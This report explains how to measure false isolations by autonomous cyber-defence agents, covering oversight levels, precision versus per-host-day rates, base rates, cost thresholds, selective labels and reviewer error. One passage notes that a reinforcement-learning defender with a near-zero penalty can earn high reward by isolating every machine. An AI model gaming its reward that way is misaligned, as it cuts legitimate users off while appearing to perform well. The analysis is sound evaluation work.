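# Measuring how often autonomous cyber-defence agents isolate legitimate systems by mistake

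## What do autonomous defence agents do, and when is an isolation wrong?

An autonomous defence agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without waiting for a person to approve them. It may cut a laptop off the network, disable an employee's account or change a server's settings. Organisations use such software because an intruder can often move from one machine to the next before an analyst has finished reading the first alert. However, the agent will sometimes act against a machine that nobody has attacked, causing an outage for its owner. Anyone can count those outages in principle, but only after deciding what counts as a mistake, and reasonable people disagree about that.

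### One isolation from start to finish

Many organisations put security software called endpoint detection and response (EDR) on each device. It continuously records which programs start, which files change and which connections open. Detection rules and machine-learning models scan this record, called telemetry, and raise an alert when a pattern looks like an attack. Traditionally, an analyst reads the alert, investigates and decides what to do.

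Microsoft has published the timeline of a case in which its Defender product did all of this alone. The customer was QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user there opened a malicious file, which launched mshta.exe, a genuine Windows program that attackers often abuse. Mshta.exe then fetched more malicious code from the attacker's server. At 09:23:20 two separate detection engines raised alerts within the same second, one on the suspicious commands and the other on the overall pattern of activity. Defender combined the alerts and found that hostile code was already running on one device, with no sign that the attack had moved to others. At 09:25:02 it selected isolation. The isolation command started 14 seconds later and finished 12 seconds after that, 128 seconds after the first alert. Reaching the decision took about four-fifths of that time.

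Isolation means cutting a device off from the network, usually leaving only a channel to the security software. The QNET machine lost its connections to the internet and to the company's internal systems. Someone using an isolated machine can still edit a file on the local disk but cannot open a shared folder, a web page or any application that runs on a server. Whether email and chat still work depends on the settings. Defender used to exempt Outlook, Teams and Skype, but Microsoft warns that these exemptions end once an administrator turns on the newer custom exclusions, whose list starts empty. Windows users get a notice that their device is isolated. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, macOS and Linux users get no notice, so they may reasonably assume that the network is down.

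Isolating a machine can also break things that depend on it, such as a colleague's spreadsheet or a nightly job. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025) explains that customers can exempt particular processes and addresses because management tools often need to keep running on an isolated device. Microsoft currently restricts automatic isolation to workstations, which mostly serve one person each. This removes the worst case, the isolation of a server that may serve thousands.

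The isolation Microsoft describes is time-limited, and an operator can end it early. But the release command normally travels over the one channel that isolation leaves open, and that channel can fail. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* lists some causes, including certain automatic proxy settings and a VPN that carries all of a device's traffic. Someone then has to get a script onto the machine and run it as an administrator. For a remote worker whose laptop was never infected, that could turn a short interruption into a lost day. Even in the well-documented QNET case, Microsoft gives a precise figure for the speed of the response but does not report when the machine came back online, so the length of the outage is unknown.

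### The range of actions and agents

Isolation is one kind of containment, which is any action that restricts a device, account or address to stop an attack. A mistake affects different people depending on the action. Disabling an account locks its owner out on every machine. Microsoft Defender's milder "contain user" action temporarily blocks a suspicious identity from reaching protected devices. Blocking an internet address or domain affects everyone who needs the service behind it.

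Some agents also patch programs or change configurations, and these repairs can themselves cause harm. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave two examples in September 2026, a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Attackers can simply move on from a failed attempt, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. Chismon added that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The broad term for this harm is false disruption, which covers any defensive action, including a patch or a configuration change, that needlessly interrupts a legitimate service.

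Agents that take these actions can use three different technologies. Commercial products such as Defender combine expert-written rules with machine learning. They group signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identify which assets the attacker controls, and choose a response from a fixed list.

Reinforcement-learning agents come mostly from research. Their designers place them in a simulated network and let them learn by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as isolating a machine or restoring it, and receives a numerical reward that reflects how well the network is doing. Over many runs it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. How readily it isolates a healthy machine depends heavily on the penalty its designers set for doing so. If that penalty is close to zero, the agent can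 earn a high reward by isolating every machine.

Language-model agents are the newest of the three. A general-purpose model reads alerts and logs as text, reasons about them and issues commands through whatever tools its operators have connected. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on with the NCSC, mentions hardening systems as one way defenders might use such models. An agent with broad tools can take actions that nobody listed in advance, so a tester cannot simply count the errors for each action on a fixed list.

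### What "without human review" means

The NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without human review.

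Defender's device isolation is hard to classify by level of human oversight. Operators can see the action and reverse it, as with a human on the loop, but at QNET no analyst acted during the 128 seconds, and an analyst would have had only 26 seconds between the decision and the completed isolation to object. When the action is this quick, a person on the loop can shorten a false isolation but will hardly ever prevent one. An error rate measured with analysts standing by to release machines therefore gives some indication of how often the agent errs, but not of how long the outages would last without those analysts.

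The phrase "without human review" can describe how an agent acts or how its isolations are scored. In this report it refers to the agent's actions, unless the text says that the scoring is automatic. On a live network, an agent may isolate a machine without human review, and an analyst may still decide later whether the isolation was right. In a simulator, the program that runs the attack tracks which machines the attacker controls, so it can score every isolation without a human judge.

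### How far unattended action had come by late 2026

Commercial products already act unattended on live networks. Microsoft Defender has automatically contained devices and disabled accounts for some time, and its automatic device isolation entered preview (a trial release open to customers) in May 2026. Another preview feature, vulnerability shielding, temporarily protects software that has not yet been patched. It is on by default and applies its controls autonomously during an active attack.

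In July 2026 Britain's NCSC described Cyber Shield, a proposed national system in which "red" AI agents would probe important networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. The organisations that own the networks would keep control. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the agents would work within set parameters but would not necessarily need human intervention. The required functions include detecting and containing intruders using information shared between organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* notes that they also include automatically blocking known malicious domains on a national scale. Adding a legitimate domain to that blocklist by mistake would cause a false disruption across the whole country.

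Most of this remains a plan. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC gave no timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had spoken of a working capability within five years. Chismon said in September that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on.

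That verdict can be reconciled with the products on sale. Defender isolates one workstation at a time, and an operator can normally undo the isolation. Cyber Shield's designers want agents that repair vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, where a bad change may be much harder to reverse. Evidence that Defender's isolation is safe would not show that these repairs are safe.

### When an isolation is false

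A false isolation is the isolation of a device that was not compromised. A device counts as compromised here if, at the moment of isolation, someone without the owner's permission controls it or is running code on it. Whether an isolation is false depends on the state of the device, not on how reasonable the alert was. The QNET isolation was not false, because hostile code was already running. If an odd but harmless script had triggered the same alerts, the isolation would have been false, even if every analyst would also have isolated the device.

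The definition works well enough for ordinary cases. Four others put it under strain.

An agent may isolate a machine that an attacker really does control but that also runs the company's payments. In an account of a 2025 intrusion, Microsoft says that responders cannot simply "turn off" domain controllers (the servers that check every sign-in on a Windows network) or service accounts without risking business continuity. Isolating such a machine may do more damage than the attacker would have done. It is still not a false isolation, because the agent correctly identified the compromise, even though it misjudged the harm of isolating the machine. It makes sense to leave the case out of the count of false isolations and record the disruption alongside that count. If a narrower action would clearly have stopped the attack, the isolation also belongs among the false disruptions, because part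 of the interruption was unnecessary. Two analysts may well disagree about whether a narrower action would have worked, since it was never tried.

Penetration tests raise a different problem, because the agent may isolate a machine used by people the owner hired to break in. This is a false isolation under a literal reading of the definition, since the testers had permission. Few security teams would call it a mistake, though, and some would be alarmed if the agent had done nothing. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* classify such alerts as "benign true positives", separate from false positives. The cleanest treatment is to report isolations during authorised tests separately and exclude them from both the errors and the total.

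Isolating a machine because of approved administrative work is a false isolation, even if the work looked suspicious. Administrators run remote commands on dozens of machines at two in the morning, often with the same tools that intruders use. When an analyst closes an alert about such work in Defender, Microsoft offers the label "Informational, expected activity", which covers security tests and also "expected unusual behavior from trusted apps and users". This label makes sense for tuning alerts, because the team would want to hear about the same activity if a stranger did it. But an alert takes an analyst a few minutes to review, while an isolation stops the administrator's work and may interrupt an upgrade. The isolation can therefore be wrong even when the alert was justified. A team that takes its error count from its alert labels will miss these cases, which are probably among the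 most common false isolations.

The hardest case is containment before an asset is compromised. Defender's predictive shielding feature uses predictions to "infer risk on noncompromised assets", according to Microsoft's documentation. When Defender sees strong signs that someone is stealing credentials on a device, it restricts the powerful accounts that were probably exposed there, whether or not anyone has misused them. In this mode, "contain user" blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones running, so an employee who is already signed in may not notice.

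The 2025 intrusion at a public-sector organisation shows why such actions are hard to score. Within a day of breaking in, the attacker had reached a domain controller and copied the entire directory's credentials. Microsoft switched on predictive shielding partway through the campaign, and the feature contained at least one top-level administrator account before the attacker had used it. The campaign tapered off on 28 July.

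Sign-in attempts that the restriction blocked are the better evidence of whether that containment was correct, though somebody must check whether they came from the attacker or the account's owner. Testing whether the attacker had abused the account would count every successful pre-emptive containment as an error, because the containment prevents the abuse. Testing whether the credential was exposed would count no containment as an error after a theft of the whole directory, because every account in the organisation would be exposed. Pre-emptive actions need to be counted separately, along with the number of legitimate sessions they blocked. This takes some care, because the activity log that Microsoft describes shows "Attack Disruption" as the performer of both predictive and ordinary actions.

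A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an agent takes 100 containment actions in a year, isolating 92 devices and restricting 8 accounts.

| What the agent acted on | Actions | Errors so far, if this row and those above count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy device, nothing suspicious going on | 3 | 3 |
| Healthy device, approved administration | 5 | 8 |
| Device in an authorised penetration test | 4 | 12 |
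| Account exposed but not yet abused | 8 | 20 |
| Compromised device, disproportionate cost | 2 | 22 |
| Compromised device, acceptable cost | 78 | not an error |

The agent's error share for the same year is either 3% or 22%, depending on which cases count as false isolations. Microsoft says it holds device isolation to 99% precision, meaning that 99% of isolations are correct, and that figure depends on the same choice. This report lists penetration tests and account restrictions separately, so by its definition the agent made 8 false isolations out of 88, or about 9%.

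## Which rate should be measured?

Eight false isolations in a year would be a bad result for an office with 50 laptops and a very good one for a bank with 100,000. Precision would be the same for both if each agent made 88 isolations, because 9% of them would be mistaken in either case. Dividing the errors by the number of machines would show the difference. Errors can also be divided by other quantities, such as the number of days, and the choice of denominator can change the reported rate a millionfold for the same agent behaviour.

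### Four outcomes and five measures

Every case that an agent judges ends in one of four ways.

| | Device compromised | Device not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Agent isolates | True positive (TP): correct isolation | False positive (FP): false isolation |
| Agent does not isolate | False negative (FN): missed attack | True negative (TN): healthy device left alone |

On a live network, the natural unit for a case is the host-day, which is one device observed for one day. Five measures can be calculated from these counts.

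| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | When the agent isolates a device, how likely is it that the device was compromised? |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How likely is the agent to isolate a given healthy device today? |
| False isolations per 1,000 host-days | 1,000 × FP / all host-days observed | How many mistakes should a network of this size expect? |
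| Share of episodes with an error | Episodes with at least one false isolation / all episodes | How likely is a test run to include a mistake? |
| Hours of legitimate service lost | Hours offline × people affected, added up over all false isolations | How much work did the mistakes cost? |

A measure's formula is a safer guide than its name. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial systems, gives the standard formula for precision but describes it as the share of "all existing attacks in the dataset" that the system detects. That share is recall, TP / (TP + FN).

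The false positive rate and the count of false isolations per 1,000 host-days are nearly equivalent, because compromised host-days are rare. A false positive rate of 0.01% is about 0.1 false isolations per 1,000 host-days. The count is easier to produce because its denominator needs only the number of devices and days, while the false positive rate strictly requires someone to establish which host-days were benign.

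Only the last measure reflects how bad each mistake was. Wrongly isolating one person's workstation for ten hours loses ten hours of work, while wrongly isolating a server with 2,000 users for fifteen minutes loses 500 hours.

The share of episodes with an error is the easiest rate to misread, because some authors call it a false positive rate. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a simulator test of language-model agents, reports a "false positive rate" of 82.5% for GPT-5.2, meaning that the model made an error in 82.5% of episodes. It took only about 0.43 wrong containment actions for each correct one.

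### The base-rate problem

The base rate is how common real compromises are among the cases the agent judges. It is usually tiny, and people tend to ignore it when they interpret an error rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained the mistake with a medical test. Suppose the test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

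The same reasoning gives the precision of any detector. If b is the base rate, d the share of real attacks that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, 1 − b is almost 1, so f has to be about as small as b for the precision to be reasonable.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, gave a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would be right in only 66% of its alarms. If it caught 70% of them, its precision would fall to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the precision of the perfect detector would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that one should measure false alarms against the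 number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of false alarms that could occur. In this report's terms, that favours measuring precision over the false positive rate.

The assumptions still look realistic. Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), a report on the security company's monitoring and incident-response services, reports about 15,000 telemetry events per device per day, broadly in line with Axelsson's guess. The service generated about 400,000 alerts in 2025. Software resolved nearly a quarter of them, and analysts dismissed about 87% of the rest as false positives. About 21,000 incidents remained, 3.8% of them high-severity. An agent that isolated a device for every alert those analysts received would have been wrong most of the time.

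Axelsson worried mainly that the person reading the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. With an autonomous agent, each false alarm that crosses its threshold becomes an outage. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They still preferred extra false positives to missed attacks, since analysts could sift through the alerts. That reasoning is sensible for an alerting tool, but it does not apply to software that isolates machines without an analyst.

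### A network of 10,000 workstations

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate is. For a particular network, however, this is simple to calculate. A hypothetical company with 10,000 workstations has 3.65 million host-days a year, almost all of them benign, and its agent makes nine correct isolations in that time.

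| False positive rate per host-day | False isolations a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,650 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 365 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 36.5 | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 3.65 | 71% |
| 0.0000025% | 0.09 | 99% |

A false positive rate of 0.01% per host-day is excellent for one employee, whose workstation would be wrongly isolated about once in 27 years. Across the company, however, the same rate would cause one false isolation a day on average, and only 9 of the year's 374 isolations would be correct. To reach 99% precision, the agent could make only one error for every 99 correct isolations. At nine correct isolations a year, that is one error every eleven years, or about 2.5 per 100 million host-days.

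The errors of the agent that makes 365 a year can be correctly reported as very different rates, depending on the unit used. If the tester treats each day on the whole network as one episode, and the errors fall at random, about 63% of episodes contain a false isolation. If an episode lasts a week, 99.9% do. If the tester divides by telemetry events, at Kaspersky's 15,000 per device per day, the rate is one error per 150 million events. Axelsson recognised this as the "unit of analysis problem" and chose ten log records as the unit, but acknowledged that different detectors and intrusions called for different units.

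### Why pooled precision says little about one customer

Precision has its own weakness because it depends on how often attacks occur. At a site with no attacks, every isolation is false, so precision is 0% however good the software is.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers of equal size, and in one year its agent makes 9,900 correct isolations and 100 false ones. The pooled precision is 99%. Suppose also that the attacks all fell on 100 of the customers, while the false isolations were spread evenly across all 1,000.

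| | Correct isolations | False isolations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers under attack | 9,900 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 900 customers not attacked | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| All 1,000 customers | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

A quiet customer would be badly wrong to expect 99 correct isolations for each mistake, but it can expect only one false isolation in ten years. The 0% is therefore alarming only to someone who does not know the count. An uneven spread of errors would do harm without changing the pooled figure, which would still be 99% if all 100 false isolations had hit one company with unusual administration tools.

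Real attacks cluster by industry. In 2025, high-severity human-driven attacks affected about two-thirds of the telecoms companies that Kaspersky monitored and none of the mass-media companies, although the number of companies monitored in some industries is probably small. Authorised exercises accounted for 23.5% of Kaspersky's high-severity incidents, the same share as real human-driven attacks. A vendor that counted isolations during such exercises as correct could report a much higher precision than it achieves against real intruders.

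Microsoft bases its 99% figure on production data, but its documentation of the feature does not give a rate per customer or per host-day with that figure. To forecast outages, a customer needs the rate per host-day on networks like its own.

### When is isolation worth the risk?

None of this settles whether a precision of 2.4% is acceptable. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost.

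Let p be the probability, given everything the agent has observed, that a device is compromised. Let D be the cost of isolating it needlessly, and L the loss that isolation would prevent if the device really is compromised. Isolating carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because the device may be healthy. Leaving it alone carries an expected loss of p × L. The agent should isolate when

p × L > (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D / (D + L)

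*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the same derivation for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

Suppose L is £500,000. If the device is an ordinary workstation and a needless isolation costs £5,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 505,000, or about 1%, so the agent should isolate the workstation even when it is very probably healthy. If the device runs the company's payments and a needless isolation costs £2 million, the threshold is 80%.

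By this reasoning, the agent with 2.4% precision may be worth having. Its 365 false isolations cost £1.8 million a year at £5,000 each, and its nine correct ones prevent £4.5 million of losses. The company saves money overall as long as a false isolation costs less than about £12,300. Some isolations may still not be worthwhile, because the threshold applies to each decision and precision is an average over all of them. If one noisy detection rule caused 200 of the false isolations and never caught an attacker, removing it would save £1 million a year without losing any correct isolations.

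D and L are the difficult part to estimate. Lee, Fan and colleagues offer a useful breakdown of the costs in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. A missed attack costs the full damage. A correct response also costs money, and the attacker may do some damage before it takes effect, so L is smaller than the full damage. If an unchecked attack would cost £600,000, the attacker has already done £90,000 of harm and the isolation itself costs £10,000, then L is £500,000. For a false alarm, Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of responding, and suggest that this penalty can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine. This is a fair way to think about D, since an employee cut off from the network loses the same access whether an attacker or the company's own software caused it.

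Lee and colleagues also scale both attack damage and response costs by the importance of the machine, from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. If D and L rise by the same factor, the threshold does not change. More important machines need a higher threshold only if the harm from an outage grows faster with importance than the harm from an attack. This is often the case for a payment server, but may not be for a server that holds everyone's passwords.

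Lee and colleagues warn that putting a figure on every cost usually misleads, so it makes sense to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, says that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A company that enters the £500,000 as the cost of a missed attack and again as a gain from a correct isolation has counted it twice.

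Many detectors produce a score that looks like the probability p but reflects the mix of examples in their training data. Elkan shows how to correct the score, assuming that attacks and benign cases each look the same in training and in use. The correction multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the base-rate odds of an attack in use to those in training. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and benign cases, and it gives the payment server a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. On a network where one case in 100,000 is an attack, the true probability is about 0.1%. An agent that compared the raw score with the 80% threshold would isolate the server, almost certainly by mistake.

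An agent can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detection system useless, and it proposes policies based on a waiting time. Another minute of observation may move p closer to 0 or 1, but the attacker keeps working meanwhile, so L shrinks.

### Why missed attacks belong beside false isolations

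An agent that never isolates anything has a false positive rate of zero and causes no lost hours of work. Its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), so a careless report could leave precision out. Axelsson makes the same point with the ROC curve, a graph of the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Every detector's curve starts where both rates are zero, which is the result of switching the detector off.

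The missing number is the missed-attack rate, FN / (TP + FN). If 12 intrusions reached the 10,000 workstations during the year and the agent described above caught nine, it missed 25%. A more cautious agent might isolate no legitimate systems but catch only two of the intrusions, missing 83%.

| | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct isolations | 9 | 2 |
| False isolations | 365 | 0 |
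| Precision | 2.4% | 100% |
| Missed-attack rate | 25% | 83% |
| Net saving if D is £5,000 | £2.7 million | £1 million |
| Net saving if D is £20,000 | −£2.8 million | £1 million |

The cautious agent does much better on any measure of false isolation, but it is the worse choice for a company whose outages cost £5,000 each. Rousson and Zumbrunn's "net benefit" makes this kind of comparison by counting each needless treatment as a fraction of a useful one, here D / L. At £5,000 an outage, the original agent's 365 false isolations cancel out 3.65 of its correct ones, which leaves it with a net benefit of 5.35, against 2 for the cautious agent. Rousson and Zumbrunn also compare every result with treating nobody and treating everybody. A company should make at least the first comparison, because an agent with a negative net benefit is worse than no agent.

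Missed attacks need a different unit from false isolations. A third of the intrusions that Kaspersky's incident responders investigated lasted a month or more, and the median length of these was 108 days. If a tester counted misses by the host-day, a 108-day intrusion on one workstation would count as much as 108 one-day intrusions. It is better to count each intrusion once and to set a time limit after which it counts as missed. Without a limit, an agent that isolates the machine on day 107 gets full credit for a correct isolation, long after the intruder has had time to take anything valuable.

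Some tests deliberately leave missed attacks out of the score. Barnes did this in OpenSec's reward to focus on whether agents choose the right actions. That is reasonable in a training exercise, but a buyer would also need the missed-attack rate.

### A minimum set of figures

A developer or vendor who publishes an error rate for an autonomous defence agent should give at least the following:

- The numbers of correct and false isolations, the precision that follows from them, and any cases left out, such as penetration tests.
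- The number of host-days observed and the false isolations per 1,000 host-days, with workstations and servers listed separately.
- The number of known intrusions, the number the agent missed, and the time limit for counting a miss.
- The hours of legitimate service lost, both in total and in the worst single case.
- For a product with many customers, the share of customers who had at least one false isolation, and the rate at the worst-affected site.

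Reports on simulator tests can also give the share of episodes with an error, provided they state how long an episode lasts and how many machines it includes. The raw counts matter more than the percentages, because readers can use them to calculate whichever rate suits their own network and to substitute their own values for D and L. The counts also show how much evidence supports a good result, since zero false isolations in 100 host-days and zero in a million both give a rate of 0%.

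## How can anyone tell that an isolation was wrong?

All of these counts require knowing which isolations were false. On a test network, the testers know because they run the attack themselves. In *PocketAgents*, for example, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) could check every block their language-model agents made against the attacker's known address. On a live network, nobody has the attacker's records, and isolating a device also cuts short the activity that would have shown whether an attack was under way.

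### Before and after the QNET isolation

In the QNET case, the evidence Defender recorded before isolating the machine is good. Hostile code was already running, which is enough to make the isolation correct. Microsoft also reports suspicious activity in the Windows registry's list of recently run commands, a sign that the code was preparing to survive a restart. Outsiders still have to trust Microsoft on one step, because its account does not identify the malicious file or the attacker's server.

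Microsoft also reports that after the isolation it saw no more downloads, no contact with the attacker's server and no attempt to reach other machines, and it lists the spread of the attack among the things that isolation prevented. None of this helps to show that the isolation was right. A machine without a network connection cannot download anything or reach other machines, so the log would have shown the same lack of activity if Defender had isolated a clean laptop.

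A lack of malicious activity after isolation may be slight evidence that the isolation was wrong. Malware that is already running can keep searching or encrypting the local disk, and Defender still receives telemetry over the channel that isolation leaves open. Suppose earlier evidence makes it 95% likely that a device is compromised, and one in five compromised devices shows malicious activity on the local disk after isolation. Seeing none lowers the probability of compromise to about 94%.

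### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Statisticians call this difficulty the selective-labels problem, in which they see outcomes only for cases treated in one particular way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it for bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would have turned up for trial only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar case from consulting for a company that made small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid it, but there was no repayment record for loans that an officer had refused and the software would have approved. A company has the same problem when it considers replacing its agent with one that is more cautious about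 isolating devices. For the devices that the old agent isolated and the new one would have left alone, nobody knows whether staying connected would have led to a breach.

Without further assumptions, such a comparison gives only a range, from the result if every unseen outcome was bad to the result if every one was good. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for estimating a single figure. Roughly, the recorded data must account for which cases have known outcomes, and similar cases must sometimes have received the opposite decision. An agent that isolates every device above a fixed threshold never meets the second condition. A company could meet it by leaving a random selection of suspicious devices connected, but few would do that with machines that are probably infected.

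Isolation is easier to judge than bail in one respect, because an examiner can look for traces of an earlier compromise, whereas nobody can examine a detained defendant to find out whether they would have come to court. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates selective labels from "intervention effects", where a decision changes the outcome itself. Isolating a device changes what happens next, but not whether the device was compromised at the moment of isolation, and a false isolation depends only on that. Pre-emptive restrictions on accounts are closer to bail, because they aim to stop an abuse that has not started.

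Missed attacks are also hard to count because nobody examines most of the devices that an agent leaves alone. The number of known intrusions is therefore a minimum.

### Where the verdicts come from

Forensic examination gives the best evidence. An examiner copies the disk and memory, then looks for hostile files, altered settings and connections to an attacker's server. Finding malware that was running at the time shows that the isolation was justified. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that it was wrong, because some malicious code exists only in memory and disappears at a restart, and an intruder who uses Windows' own tools may leave traces that look like an administrator's work. Examiners therefore need the option to answer "undetermined".

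How a tester handles those undetermined cases can change the result a lot. Suppose examiners look at the 88 isolations from the earlier example and find 64 correct, 6 false and 18 undetermined. The false share is then between 7% and 27%. Leaving out the 18 gives 8.6%, which is accurate only if the undetermined cases resemble the others. Counting them all as correct gives the lowest figure, 7%, so a vendor will be tempted to do that.

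Full examinations take time, so most companies will probably rely on whichever analyst picks up the incident. Analysts differ over what counts as a "false positive", and they use the term differently from an engineer measuring false isolations. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. Most of these turned out to be what another interviewee called "benign triggers", where the rule fires as intended but the activity has a legitimate business reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

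Isolating the machine that recorded the furniture sale would still be a false isolation, just as it would be for a machine doing approved administrative work. The 99% figure is also one person's impression, not a count. In the survey, one respondent found that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another found 50 in 200.

Analysts' incentives can also affect their verdicts. Alahmadi and colleagues heard that analysts who monitor other companies' networks pass on doubtful alarms for fear of looking incompetent, which makes a healthy device more likely to be recorded as compromised. They also heard that some centres assess staff by the number of cases they close, which rewards analysts for choosing whichever verdict is quickest.

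Even without these pressures, analysts make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six cases drawn from its past alarms. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. They gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 instances, or 83%, counting blanks as wrong. When they did answer, they called 5 of 46 harmless cases malicious and dismissed 4 of 23 malicious ones.

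The analysts gave a correct reason for only 22 of their 60 correct verdicts. Some justified calling a script malicious by saying that the EDR software had recognised it as malicious. An analyst who reasons this way about an isolation is repeating the agent's verdict, so their agreement is not evidence that the agent was right. It would be better to show reviewers the telemetry before the agent's verdict.

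The study also shows how hard it is to write a reliable answer key. Moosmann and colleagues scored one case, a Windows connectivity check, as a false alarm. According to a footnote, however, the machine should never have produced such traffic, and the alarm was true. If that case is scored as a true alarm, the analysts' overall accuracy falls from 83% to 75%.

User complaints are easy to collect, but they measure inconvenience. The owner of an infected laptop will complain about losing the network just as loudly as the owner of a healthy one, while someone who is on holiday or blames the wifi will not complain. Early releases are also ambiguous. An operator may release a device because it was healthy, because somebody has cleaned it, or because a manager needs it for a presentation. Defender's isolation also ends automatically after a time limit, so a false isolation can end without anyone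 judging whether it was correct. Complaints and early releases are useful for choosing cases to investigate, but neither is a count of errors.

Change records, which list planned work on a network, can explain activity that looks hostile. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, all 12 analysts recognised a scheduled security scan, and most of them could explain it because the company's asset database identified the scanner. A matching record is good evidence that an isolation was false, though an intruder may also strike during a maintenance window. The records are often incomplete, so a missing one is little evidence either way. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool, which neither the analysts nor the networking team at the next desks had known about.

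The remaining option is to have a second model judge every isolation. Microsoft says it classifies detections as true or false by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and expert-led classification. It does not say how many cases each method settles or how often the resulting labels are wrong. If the second model uses the same telemetry as the agent and was trained on the same past incidents, it may also mistake an unusual but legitimate script for an attack. The false isolation would then be recorded as correct.

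### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Suppose the judge labels each isolation as correct or false. Its sensitivity is the share of false isolations that it labels false, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct isolations that it wrongly labels false. The share of isolations it labels false is then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

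which rearranges to

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and labels 3% of isolations false. The true share of false isolations is (3% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 1.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the isolations that the judge labelled false were therefore correct, so the base-rate problem affects the judge as well as the agent.

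If the same judge labels only 1% of isolations false, the formula gives −1.1%, which is impossible for a true share. Either the count is unusually low by chance, or the judge's false-alarm rate on these isolations is below 2%. In both cases the judge's labels cannot establish the true share, and reporting it as 0% would hide this. Confirming 99% precision means measuring a false share of 1%, so a vendor needs a judge whose false-alarm rate is well below 1% or very precisely known.

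Hurried analysts would do far worse than this judge. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts dismissed 4 of 23 malicious cases. Dismissing a real attack is the same mistake as calling a correct isolation false, so their false-alarm rate was 17%. If 1% of isolations were truly false, reviewers with the analysts' error rates would report about 18%. The 17% comes from few cases, and a proper examination should be much more accurate than the roughly five minutes the analysts had for each. The result is still a good reason not to treat quick verdicts as the truth.

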